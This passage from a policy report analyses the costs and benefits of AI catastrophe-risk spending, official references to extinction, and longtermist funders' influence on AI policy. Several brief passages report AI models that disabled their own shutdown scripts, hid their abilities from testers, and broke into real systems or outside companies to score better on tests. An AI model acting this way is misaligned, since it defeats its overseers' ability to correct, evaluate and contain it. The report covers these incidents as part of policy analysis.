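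1. Fewer than nine billion people will be alive, so each American has at least a 5/9 chance of dying if the catastrophe happens. The package therefore cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million each, the lowest of the department's values, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the government pays everything at the start and the benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting at 7% reduces it to $646 billion.

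That is still well above the package's $400 billion cost, which is about $1,200 per American. The package lowers each American's risk of death by about one in 1,800. That reduction is close enough to the risks in the wage studies for the department's prices to be a reasonable guide.

About 80% of the American life-years saved would go to people who were alive in 2025, and most of the rest to children born over the following ten years. The calculation leaves out everyone born later and everyone outside the United States.

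Shulman and Thornley chose cautious figures on purpose. They consider a cut of 0.5 points more realistic, which changes the result a great deal:

| Cut in risk | Value of a life | Discount rate | Benefit | Benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points, people alive in 2025 only | $7 million | 7% | $517 billion | $1.30 |
| 0.1 points | $7 million | 7% | $646 billion | $1.60 |
| 0.5 points | $7 million | 7% | $3.2 trillion | $8 |
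| 0.5 points | $11.8 million | 3% | $8.05 trillion | $20 |

The estimated cut in risk matters most here and has the least evidence behind it. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a vast number of worlds that all fit what we know about ours. They find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This explains what the estimate means but gives no evidence that it is right.

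### The AI item by itself

AI safety and governance get up to $10 billion of this package, or about 3% of the roughly $320 billion that Shulman and Thornley itemise before rounding up. Roughly 94% is for pandemics.

The pandemic measures can also be justified without forecasting an unprecedented disaster. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures cost. There is no comparable record of AI disasters, so this argument, the strongest part of the calculation, gives little support to frontier AI policy.

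The AI item therefore has to be assessed separately. If cutting the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, the $10 billion programme breaks even if it cuts that risk by 0.1 × 10/646, or about 0.0015 points. This is a reduction of about 1.5 in 100,000. Counting only people alive in 2025 raises the break-even reduction to about 2 in 100,000.

Shulman and Thornley take their estimate of AI risk from the philosopher Toby Ord, author of *The Precipice*. Ord puts the existential risk from AI at 10% over a century, or about 1% a decade if spread evenly. On that estimate, the programme would have to remove only about 1/700 of the risk to justify its cost. If the true risk were a hundred times smaller, it would have to remove about 15%, which is a lot for a research programme to achieve. If the risk were a thousand times smaller, the programme would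 cost more than it was worth even if it eliminated the risk entirely.

So someone can support the spending even if they think Ord's figure is much too high, but not if they think the danger is close to zero. The calculation is not evidence against that second view.

### Jones on how much of GDP to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much of its income a society should spend to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone. He begins with the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

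The basic model has these assumptions:

- AI poses a single 1% risk of extinction, ten years from now.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- A life is worth $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption, and future generations are worth nothing.

Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. To allow for uncertainty, Jones also ran the model ten million times with different values, including extinction risks from 0% to 2%. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third, where the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. If Jones adds concern for a future population only as large as today's, the original 15.8% rises to 29.5%.

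However, the basic result is hard to reconcile with Jones's own figures. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person. At $10 million a life, lowering the risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000 per person, so the policy costs about four times what it is worth.

The likely cause is that the model weighs the risk reduction from ten years of spending against only one year's lost consumption. Jones's simple test for when to spend nothing multiplies three numbers: the fraction of removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate (0.5), the number of years (10) and the value of removing that risk, in years of income (0.6). Spending is not worthwhile if the product is below 1, and here it is 3. If the model also counted the cost for all ten years, the 10 would cancel out, the product would be 0.3, and the best policy under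 these assumptions would be to spend nothing.

This doesn't undermine the general argument, because the assumption about effectiveness is very pessimistic. Shulman and Thornley assume that a dollar reduces risk about 30 times as much. Jones also gives a rougher estimate, assuming that 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its size. The result is spending of 1.8% of income, or about 0.2% of GDP a year if spread over ten years. In today's American economy, that is more than $50 billion a year, compared with the less than $100 million a year that Shulman and Thornley think the world spends on preventing an AI catastrophe.

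The most important disagreement is therefore about how far spending on safety can reduce the risk, and Jones acknowledges that nobody knows. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) reports that Jones recommends spending at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, but admits that "I can't tell you exactly what the right number is".

### Old guesses about a fast-moving technology

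Shulman and Thornley call their AI estimates "the most speculative" of the three. They cite Ord's 2020 estimate and a 2022 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human power. They concede that researchers in an earlier survey gave implausibly different answers when the questions changed slightly.

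All these estimates predate the 2026 models and the tests in which some of those models broke into outside companies. Faster progress probably puts more of the century's risk in this decade than an even spread would. It also leaves less time for research to help. The break-ins are weak evidence about the chance that a loss of control kills five billion people.

Ord doubted that the calculation would persuade officials, because analysts usually disapprove of large spending decisions that depend on speculative numbers. Thornley replied that an unbiased estimate, even a speculative one, is as likely to be too low as too high. That is true, but many critics of AI forecasts dispute that the estimates are unbiased. People who already worry about AI are more likely to study its dangers, so their estimates may be too high.

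Ord also pointed out that a package can pass a cost-benefit test on average while some of its parts fail. Thornley agreed that a fuller analysis should address this. The AI item does fairly well when tested alone, but only because it costs little and a small effect would justify that cost.

Smaller countries have a harder time justifying the whole package. Ord noted that Britain has a fifth as many people as the United States and values a life at about a fifth as much, so its benefit would be 25 times smaller, or about $26 billion against a cost of $400 billion. Thornley suggested that countries could share the cost, though Ord replied that international agreements are notoriously hard to reach.

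A country can also fund a smaller programme. With a life valued at £2 million and future benefits discounted at the Treasury's rate of 3.5% a year, the £15 million that started Britain's Alignment Project would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade by about three in ten million. No one knows whether £15 million of grants can do even that, but the amount at stake is small.

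### When safety means delay

A research budget costs what it costs, but a rule that holds back a useful model also takes away whatever people would have done with it. Suppose a new model would add 1% to American GDP, or about $310 billion a year. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, the measures break even at very different points:

| Measure | Cost | Cut in catastrophe risk needed |
|---|---|---|
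| AI safety and governance work for a decade | $10 billion | 1 in 65,000 |
| A 30-day delay | $25 billion | 1 in 25,000 |
| A one-year delay | $310 billion | 1 in 2,100 |

A month's delay is easy to defend if officials use it well. To justify its costs, a year's delay needs to have about half the effect that Shulman and Thornley claim for their entire package. The costs would be lower if other models could do most of what the delayed model would do, or if companies could use the time to fix security flaws that would have cost them money.

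Delaying a model can also lead to deaths. Shulman and Thornley project that 6.45% of Americans will die of other causes within ten years, or about two million people a year. If the model would have helped doctors prevent 1% of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to about 21,000 more deaths.

In earlier work, Jones found that people might accept fairly large risks of extinction to get the benefits of AI if it also reduced deaths from other causes. *The AI Dilemma*, which summarizes and extends that work for non-economists, adds the possibility of pausing deployment to work on safety, and of economic growth from other sources. This other growth weakens the case for accepting high risks, since a society that waits still gets richer.

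Standard discounting also misses an advantage of waiting. A government can release a model later, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded. Freeman and Groom recommend that when losses are irreversible, analysts include option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. That value is highest when a short delay would teach officials a lot, so it is a stronger argument for a month of good testing than for an indefinite pause.

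### Why the longtermist argument "overshoots"

Shulman and Thornley are not hostile to longtermism, but they want longtermists to use cost-benefit analysis in politics because they think the best-known longtermist argument would justify too much. Its premises are that the future population could be enormous, that future lives will be good on average, and that more good lives make the world better. A government that accepted these premises would have reason to impose huge burdens on people now alive for tiny reductions in existential risk.

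In the earlier example, an AI safety programme that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million saves a hundred million expected future lives. At $11.8 million each, without discounting, those lives are worth $1,180 trillion, or about 38 years of American GDP.

Shulman and Thornley describe what a government might do if it counted distant generations. It could pay scientists large salaries to stay away from technologies that pose even a very small risk. It could build remote or underground colonies whose residents would live permanently apart from everyone else, ready to restart civilisation. To fund this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks. They call the policy "democratically unacceptable", meaning that no democratic government could adopt it and keep it. Cost-benefit analysis avoids this problem because it is based on what living citizens are willing to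 pay.

They also argue that longtermists would lose little by accepting this limit. The cheapest and most effective measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, and each further measure has less risk left to remove. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people, and any such outbreak has a 10% chance of ending civilisation. The total risk of civilisation ending this way is 1%. Safer laboratories that halve the chance of an outbreak lower the total risk to 0.5%. An early-warning system that then halves the chance of an outbreak ending civilisation removes only another 0.25 percentage points.

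Ord rejects the claim that longtermism would have governments demand too much of their citizens. A person can believe that everyone matters equally, whenever they live, and still think there are limits to what a government may demand. Most people who believe that foreigners matter equally do not conclude that their country must give away nearly all its wealth. Longtermists can also take account of what voters will accept. Ord's own proposal is modest. He would raise spending on existential risks at least a hundredfold, from less than a thousandth of a percent of world output, and perhaps aim for 1% in the long run.

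Thornley answered that the charge of overshooting was aimed only at the best-known longtermist argument, and that others avoid the problem. But a government can't use those other arguments to decide where to stop. An official with a billion dollars needs to know how much risk reduction would justify spending it, and can't work that out from a general belief that the future matters.

Ord is right that longtermists can accept limits, and officials do need a figure, as Thornley argues. But a cost-benefit figure is only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate it. Those probabilities are less reliable for AI than for road safety, so the figure gives less guidance on AI.

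Ord and Thornley also disagreed about democracy. Ord argued that elected leaders may act on moral grounds before the public agrees with them, citing the end of slavery. Thornley accepted that people may campaign on behalf of future generations, but objected to governments imposing heavy burdens well beyond what citizens are willing to pay.

Some citizens would pay to protect future people they will never meet, and cost-benefit analysis can still count that willingness to pay. The US Justice Department did something similar when it assessed rules on access to public buildings, considering what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to help those who do. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year to protect humanity's long-term prospects, the government could use that to justify a longtermist policy of spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could rebuild.

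### What governments have published

No government appears to have published an analysis that puts a price on a frontier AI catastrophe and compares that price with the cost of its rules. The European Commission published an impact assessment with its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, but legislators added the duties for general-purpose models during later negotiations.

American agencies have had to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations since the Reagan administration. Courts have struck down rules when agencies paid too little attention to the results. This requirement has mostly not applied to federal AI policy, because presidential instructions to officials and voluntary agreements with companies are not agency regulations. It does not bind state legislatures either. The British manual covers public spending as well as regulation, but ministers announced the AI Security Institute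 and the Alignment Project without publishing any estimate of how much risk either would remove.

Ministers may have good reason to avoid publishing a probability of catastrophe, since a made-up number would be easy to attack. They could publish a break-even figure instead. An official defending a 30-day delay could state its cost and how large a cut in risk would justify it. Critics could then argue about whether a month of testing would reduce risk that much.

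## Official texts that mention extinction or future generations

Ministers have been more willing to mention extinction than to publish a probability for it. The laws and executive orders on frontier models do not use the word, but other official texts mention extinction, human survival or future generations. They include leaders' speeches, an American law on disasters in general, Chinese guidance on AI and a United Nations declaration. These texts are the best evidence against the claim that governments avoid appealing to the far future. The evidence is stronger where a text treats extinction as bad because future people would never exist, rather than because living people would die, and where someone had to act as a result.

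### Two leaders and one sentence

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), given a week before the Bletchley summit, Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, warned first about weapons, terrorism and crime. He then described "the most unlikely but extreme cases", in which humanity loses control of AI completely, and read out the 2023 statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He told people not to lose sleep over it and admitted that some experts think it will never happen. He argued for acting anyway because the consequences would be "incredibly serious" and because the companies building the technology were themselves warning of it.

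Sunak weighed a small probability against an enormous loss, as a longtermist might, but he described the loss in terms of his listeners and their families. He promised to keep "you" safe, spoke of "you and your children", and said that people go into politics to give "our children and grandchildren a better future". A grandchild born in 2050 might live into the 2130s but is unlikely to live beyond them.

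In the speech, Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute and cited £100 million already invested in a taskforce on AI safety. He also mentioned almost £1 billion for a supercomputer and £2.5 billion for quantum computers. He placed no duty on companies, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand". The weapons and crimes he had listed first would have justified the institute without the passage on extinction.

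Ursula von der Leyen had quoted the same sentence six weeks earlier, in her 2023 State of the Union address. She called the threats "very real" and said the technology was moving faster than its developers had expected. She then asked legislators to finish the AI Act and proposed a global panel of experts modelled on the one for climate change. She also offered AI start-ups the use of Europe's public supercomputers to train their models, which suggests that extinction was not her main concern.

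The AI Act led to binding duties, but the warning cannot have been the original reason for it, because the Commission proposed the law in April 2021, two years before the extinction statement existed. Von der Leyen used the phrase "future generations" once in the part of her address on climate policy, where she said they should live on a healthy planet.

### Harris's use of "existential"

In a speech at the American embassy in London on the day the Bletchley summit opened, Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, said that AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons could endanger humanity's existence and required global action. She then described an older man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit images, and about the family of a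 young father who is wrongly jailed because of biased facial recognition.

Harris deliberately stretched the word "existential" to cover harms that ruin one person's life, which are not existential risks in the philosophers' sense. She wanted these harms to get some of the attention that threats to humanity were getting that week. She was making a version of the priority claim on behalf of a government that was also asking developers to report on catastrophic risks.

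The harms to individuals led to a binding requirement for federal agencies. Harris announced draft rules for the agencies' own use of AI, and the White House budget office finalized them in March 2024. Agencies had until December 2024 to adopt safeguards for systems that affected people's rights or safety, or stop using those systems. Trump's budget office replaced the rules in April 2025.

### An American law that defines existential risk

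Congress defined existential risk in law ten months before the Bletchley summit. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, now in Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code, defines it as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". Congress left out the permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects, which philosophers also include in their definition and which depends most on the far future.

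The act covers pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and threats from emerging technologies. The homeland security secretary and the head of the federal emergency agency must report to Congress every ten years on the risk over the next 30 years. They must include expert estimates of each threat's likelihood, where credible estimates are feasible, and list even threats with a "very low likelihood".

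Adding that last requirement to the list takes almost no effort, so a government could include it without a longtermist motive. A critic could still see longtermist thinking in it, since very unlikely disasters seem worth a government's time only if the stakes are huge. The 30-year limit doesn't show whether the motive is longtermist, because someone who cares about the year 50,000 also wants to prevent an extinction in the next 30 years.

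The planning duties show more clearly whom Congress had in mind. Officials must prepare a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs, such as food and water, after a catastrophe. Under the U.S. Code, they must assume that the catastrophe has disabled several kinds of infrastructure, overwhelmed state and local governments, and left the armed forces unable to help much. The strategy is meant to help survivors, so it would have no use after an extinction.

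Supporters also cited recent experience. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats*, which backed a bill by Senators Rob Portman and Gary Peters, said pandemics and climate change had caught the government "flat-footed". An earlier version of the bill would have had the president set up an interagency committee, according to ProPublica's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022). In the final act, Congress instead told the two officials to coordinate with other departments, and gave the secretary no new authority beyond organising the assessments and reports.

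The first assessment under the act appeared in 2024, after its December 2023 deadline. The research organisation RAND carried it out for the government and examined AI as one of six dangers (RAND, 2024). The act has led to work by officials and researchers, but it places no duty on anyone who builds a frontier model.

A second American document, a report that the State Department paid for and outside contractors delivered in March 2024, used stronger words. TIME quoted its warning in the headline *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*. The report's three writers spoke with more than 200 officials, experts and company employees. They argued from national security, comparing the possible effect of artificial general intelligence on world security with that of the first nuclear weapons. They wanted the government to make it illegal to train models with more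 than a certain amount of computation, but neither Biden nor Trump did so.

### Human survival in Chinese guidance

Chinese officials have gone furthest in writing about human survival in a text specifically on AI. In September 2025, TC260, a committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI, released its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 under the direction of the national internet regulator. The framework warned that AI might one day compete with humans for control.

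Sheehan and Singer (2025) write in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the framework discusses catastrophic risks in more depth than the previous year's did. The committee feared that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and recommended keeping material on these weapons out of training data. To address loss of control, it suggested using "circuit breakers and one-click control" in extreme situations.

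Two Chinese experts explained the framework in more dramatic terms. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that it had brought existential risks into policy. His examples were weapons of mass destruction and AI that nobody can control, both of which would kill people now alive. According to the state newspaper China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote on the regulator's website that the framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and "the long-term survival of humanity". That phrase is closer to an appeal to the far future than anything Sunak or von der Leyen said. But Wang gave no time span, and his phrase is weak evidence of the regulator's own reasons because he was interpreting the framework.

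A year later, TC260 put survival into the first principle of its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which calls for timely action against risks to the public's lawful rights, the public interest, national security, and human survival and development. Chinese officials constantly use "development" to mean economic and social progress in the present, though the word could conceivably include a civilisation's distant prospects.

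The evidence in the new framework is also recent. The preface cites signs that AI has begun to improve itself and raises the possibility that humans will be unable to control its speed and direction. A boxed passage describes models that disabled their own shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers, or broke into real systems to get better test scores. In its statement of principles, the committee calls promoting AI innovation the first priority.

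Neither version binds companies. Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, told CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can use the third version as a yardstick when they supervise a company. This gives it some force, because a company that ignores it can expect difficult questions from regulators.

The guidance may also become binding. Version 2.0 introduced five grades of risk, the highest being "extremely serious", according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Ten days after releasing it, the committee invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risk. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. But the standards that had taken effect by October 2025 covered the labelling of AI-generated content. Sheehan and Singer also point out that China's binding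 AI rules have mostly come from the wish to control politically sensitive material, and they do not expect that to change.

### What "future generations" means in law

For decades, governments have passed laws to protect future generations, mainly environmental laws. In practice, officials and judges apply them with a horizon of a few decades, although the mention of people not yet born can make them look longtermist on a quick reading.

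The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 is among the strongest official texts on future generations. Welsh public bodies must try to meet present needs without making it harder for future generations to meet theirs. Under government guidance, they should look at least ten years ahead, and preferably 25. A commissioner monitors their work and can make recommendations, which they must follow unless they have a good reason not to. A council planning a road would have to consider traffic and flooding in 2050, but it would not be expected to consider conditions in the year 3000.

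Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered a similar period when it ruled on the country's climate law in March 2021. The German constitution tells the state to protect the natural foundations of life for future generations as well. The law set yearly emission limits up to 2030 but said too little about later years. By one official estimate, Germany could emit another 6.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020 onwards and still do its share, and the law allowed it to emit most of that by 2030. The court found that this would force drastic cuts on people in the 2030s and 2040s, and so threatened their freedom.

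In that part of the ruling, the court considered only the freedom of people already alive. Some of those who brought the case were teenagers or younger, and the court noted that people not yet born have no individual rights that anyone could assert for them. Parliament responded within months by tightening the 2030 target and moving the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. So a legal text about future generations can have large effects, but the court based its decision on young people's rights.

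Both laws also assume that future people will exist, and concern the conditions they will live in, such as the state of the rivers or the size of the remaining carbon budget. The longtermist argument about extinction concerns whether those people will live at all. Read literally, a duty to leave future generations able to meet their needs does not rule out extinction, because people who are never born have no unmet needs. A court would surely avoid that reading, most easily by pointing to the people the disaster would kill.

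### The United Nations declaration

In September 2024, world leaders adopted a Declaration on Future Generations as an annex to the UN's Pact for the Future. They defined future generations as all people who do not yet exist and who will inherit this planet. The definition has no time limit, so it includes people born in the year 50,000. This is the clearest case of an official text that is meant to protect people in the far future as well as those born sooner.

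The definition still assumes that these generations "will inherit" the Earth, so it gives no weight to the loss if they never exist. Leaders made commitments on peace, poverty, discrimination, the environment and new technology. None of these depends on the longer period, because all would help people born in the next few decades. The declaration is not binding and came without a budget. Its main practical result is a General Assembly meeting in 2028 to review progress.

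The leaders wrote in the pact itself that they faced "rising catastrophic and existential risks". The practical result for AI, though, came from a different annex, the Global Digital Compact, which mostly deals with internet access, human rights and data. In it, governments agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI, which later examined the Hugging Face breach. Sunak and von der Leyen had both asked for a similar panel.

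### A bill on superintelligence

A few American legislators have proposed laws that both mention a threat to humanity and impose duties on developers. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of the most advanced models to put them through an Energy Department testing programme before release, or pay at least $1 million a day. The programme would also help Congress judge whether AI could reach superintelligence, escape human control or threaten humanity's existence.

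Hawley and Blumenthal's bill goes well beyond Trump's order on "super intelligence", which only renamed AI. It also comes closest of these texts to attaching a heavy obligation to a danger of extinction. But they justified it by citing national security, public safety, competitiveness, civil liberties and the labour market, and it has not become law.

### How far these texts qualify the finding

Leaders have quoted warnings about extinction, Congress has defined it, and China's regulators treat human survival as something to protect. When governments have placed duties on frontier model developers, however, the reasons they give concern people who are alive now or will be soon. The UN declaration also covers people much further in the future, but it places no duties on those developers.

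The texts also give little explanation of why extinction would be bad. Neither Sunak nor Congress said whether the people who would never be born added to the loss. They did not need to decide, because saving people alive today could justify any burden either of them proposed.

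## How far longtermist funders and advocates shaped policy

Campaigners concerned about the far future can persuade a government to pass a law to protect people alive today. The official text would look the same without their influence, so the claim that frontier AI policy comes from people with a longtermist outlook has to rest on other evidence, such as who paid for staff, who supplied drafts and who got what they asked for.

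Advocates can influence policy to different degrees. They have access when officials employ them or listen to them, and they help draft policy when their proposals or wording reach the text, though a bill they helped write may still die in committee. They change the outcome only if the government would otherwise have done something else. This is the hardest to show, because nobody can observe what the government would have done without them.

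### Fellows in Congress

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that the three senators leading the work on AI legislation with Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, each had one of these fellows. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licensing AI developers, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI.

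Many of the fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains technology experts and places them in government. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Open Philanthropy provided Horizon's first $2.9 million. Good Ventures, another foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, gave $11.8 million in 2023. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and that fellows' work is "entirely driven by their host organization". It had placed fellows with nine Republican and six Democratic offices, and some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI.

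Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, still sees a conflict of interest, because fellows may help write rules in which their funder has a stake. His objection holds even if Horizon never instructs its fellows, since a funder can influence policy by choosing which experts a senator can have for free. The complaint about secrecy is weaker. Lazzaro wrote that Open Philanthropy was wielding influence "covertly", but it had named on its website the first 15 fellows of its own technology policy programme, who worked on AI or biosecurity.

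All this shows that longtermist funders and advocates had access to policymakers, but there is much less evidence that they drafted policy. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, had hosted a Horizon fellow before he introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best AI chips. His office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had worked on the bill. Congress left the measure out of that year's defence act, and it has not passed Blumenthal's licensing scheme either. The fellowships may influence policy more slowly, because many fellows go on to permanent government jobs.

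### RAND and Biden's order

The evidence of drafting is much stronger for Executive Order 14110. In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the section on reporting rules for frontier models. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, repeated these findings in a letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). A RAND spokesperson had described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions, and RAND later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. The Examiner reported that Matheny had told colleagues shortly before the signing that RAND's analyses informed "a key executive action". These statements can all be true if Matheny's staff did the drafting.

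Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion, and he used it for policy training and research on emerging technology. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation* records another $10.5 million in October 2023, the month Biden signed the order. That grant probably came too late to pay for much of the drafting, though the earlier one could have. Open Philanthropy later added $6 million for RAND's technology and security centre. But the White House had other reasons to consult RAND, which runs four research centres for the federal government.

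Six weeks before Biden signed, Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, had proposed six measures to a Senate subcommittee. Jeff Alstott was a senior scientist at RAND who had previously worked in the White House. Cruz wrote that the order "captures all six" of his recommendations. It did take up nearly every subject on the list, but usually in a weaker form:

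| What Alstott asked for | What Biden ordered |
|---|---|
| Owners of clusters with more than about 10,000 advanced chips report them, secure them and check who uses them for very large jobs | Owners report the largest clusters; identity checks and reports cover foreign customers |
| Developers of models above 10^26 operations follow security procedures | Developers above the same threshold report what security they have |
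| Independent reviewers assess frontier models, and officials can hold back unsafe ones | Developers report the results of their own tests |
| Companies and agencies get a safe harbour for sharing safety problems | An advisory board gives advice on AI security |
| Suppliers of synthetic genes check all customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences | Researchers with federal funding buy from suppliers that screen |

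The executive order's threshold of 10^26 operations matches RAND's, which is a good sign that RAND's proposals reached the text. But the White House left out Alstott's strongest request, a review that could stop a release, like the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. The evidence is therefore fairly strong that RAND influenced the drafting, but not that it changed the outcome, because Biden's staff might have written similar reporting rules with other advisers. In any case, Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

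Alstott warned that a lone attacker might eventually be able to cause a pandemic "killing millions", and did not appeal to future generations. Matheny (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told senators that the use of AI to develop cyber weapons and bioweapons kept him up at night. The Examiner quotes a description of Matheny as a "luminary in the effective altruist community", but he had also worked at the intelligence community's research agency. His career fits both the claim that the policy originated with longtermists and the explanation that security officials were worried for their own reasons.

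The same is true of Benjamin Buchanan, whom Matheny brought into the Biden White House from a Georgetown University think tank. Matheny had founded the think tank, and Open Philanthropy gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) cites a description of Buchanan as "one of the key architects" of limits on chip exports to China. This is better evidence of a changed outcome than the evidence about the congressional fellows, because Buchanan helped make policy himself.

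Buchanan replied that he had followed all ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". Georgetown paid his salary and the government reimbursed the university, so Open Philanthropy was not paying for his White House work. The Examiner also points out that donors often choose people who already agree with them, in which case the money helps those people advance but doesn't change their views.

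### Who staffed the British taskforce

The taskforce that became Britain's AI Safety Institute was open about whom it hired. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) progress report that the responsible department had one frontier AI researcher when he arrived in June. Eleven weeks later, his team included people from Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Others came from Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, all three of which Open Philanthropy had funded. The AI Safety Institute reported that the taskforce had tripled its research capacity by the end of October and had 11 partner organisations.

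The first seven advisers were Yoshua Bengio; Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher; three national security officials, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency; a senior doctor; and Matt Clifford, an investor who was helping to prepare the Bletchley summit. Hogarth also signed up partners with different interests, including Trail of Bits, a security firm, and the Collective Intelligence Project, which was to help test models' effects on society. Heidy Khlaaf, who led the work at Trail of Bits, later joined the AI Now Institute, which has criticised the British institute.

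The influence of safety groups is easiest to see in the choice of tests. ARC Evals, a non-profit partner, had already checked OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for the ability to copy themselves and adapt, and the British institute later tested for similar abilities. Very few people were doing such work in 2023, so without these groups Britain would probably have started later or tested less for loss of control. There is a good case that they changed the research programme, though it placed no duty on companies.

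The shortage of experts also weakens the inference that ministers shared the funders' philosophy, because a minister who cared only about the next five years would have had to recruit from much the same places. Open Philanthropy's main influence may have been on the supply of experts, since it had spent years paying to build the field. Müller and Spielkamp put its spending on AI safety research at $336 million.

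### Who wanted the state laws

In California, a bill's sponsors are outside groups that propose it and usually help write it, so their role in drafting is public. SB 1047 had three sponsors. One was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement and had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy. Another was Encode Justice, a youth group that began in 2020 by opposing the use of algorithms in bail decisions. The third was Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on guaranteed income and corporate power. The last two also sponsored SB 53, along with the Secure AI Project, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

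The committee lists more than 50 supporters of SB 53. They include the Future of Life Institute, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Existential Risk Observatory, but also California's federation of labour unions, a council of iron workers, Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction. The iron workers are unlikely to have backed the bill out of concern for the far future.

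The sponsors of SB 1047 probably changed the outcome. Without the bill there would have been no veto, no working group and perhaps no SB 53. But they got far less than they first asked for, losing both the ban on unreasonably dangerous models and the outside audits.

The opponents' influence is better documented. The Assembly committee had approved a stronger version of SB 53 by 10 votes to 0. In a later analysis, it attributed many cuts, including the loss of audits and the lower maximum penalty, to "opposition concerns". Legislators also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, which exempted more developers from the heavier duties. They removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers, whistleblower protection for contractors, and the requirement that companies publish risk assessments of models they use internally.

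The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before paying a penalty, and objected to whistleblower rules written for a single industry. Legislators conceded neither point. In New York, the sponsors of the RAISE Act, Assemblyman Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, lost their ban on releasing dangerous models after the technology industry pressed Governor Hochul for changes.

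### Regulatory capture and the money against regulation

David Sacks offers a different account of where these laws come from. In October 2025, as Trump's AI adviser, he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry bends rules for its own benefit. Sacks repeated the charge in late 2026, about Dario Amodei's proposals for federal legislation. He attributes the laws to a profit motive, which doesn't depend on concern for people in the far future.

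Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. The Washington Examiner reports that his stake had grown to about $500 million by 2025, when he transferred it to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

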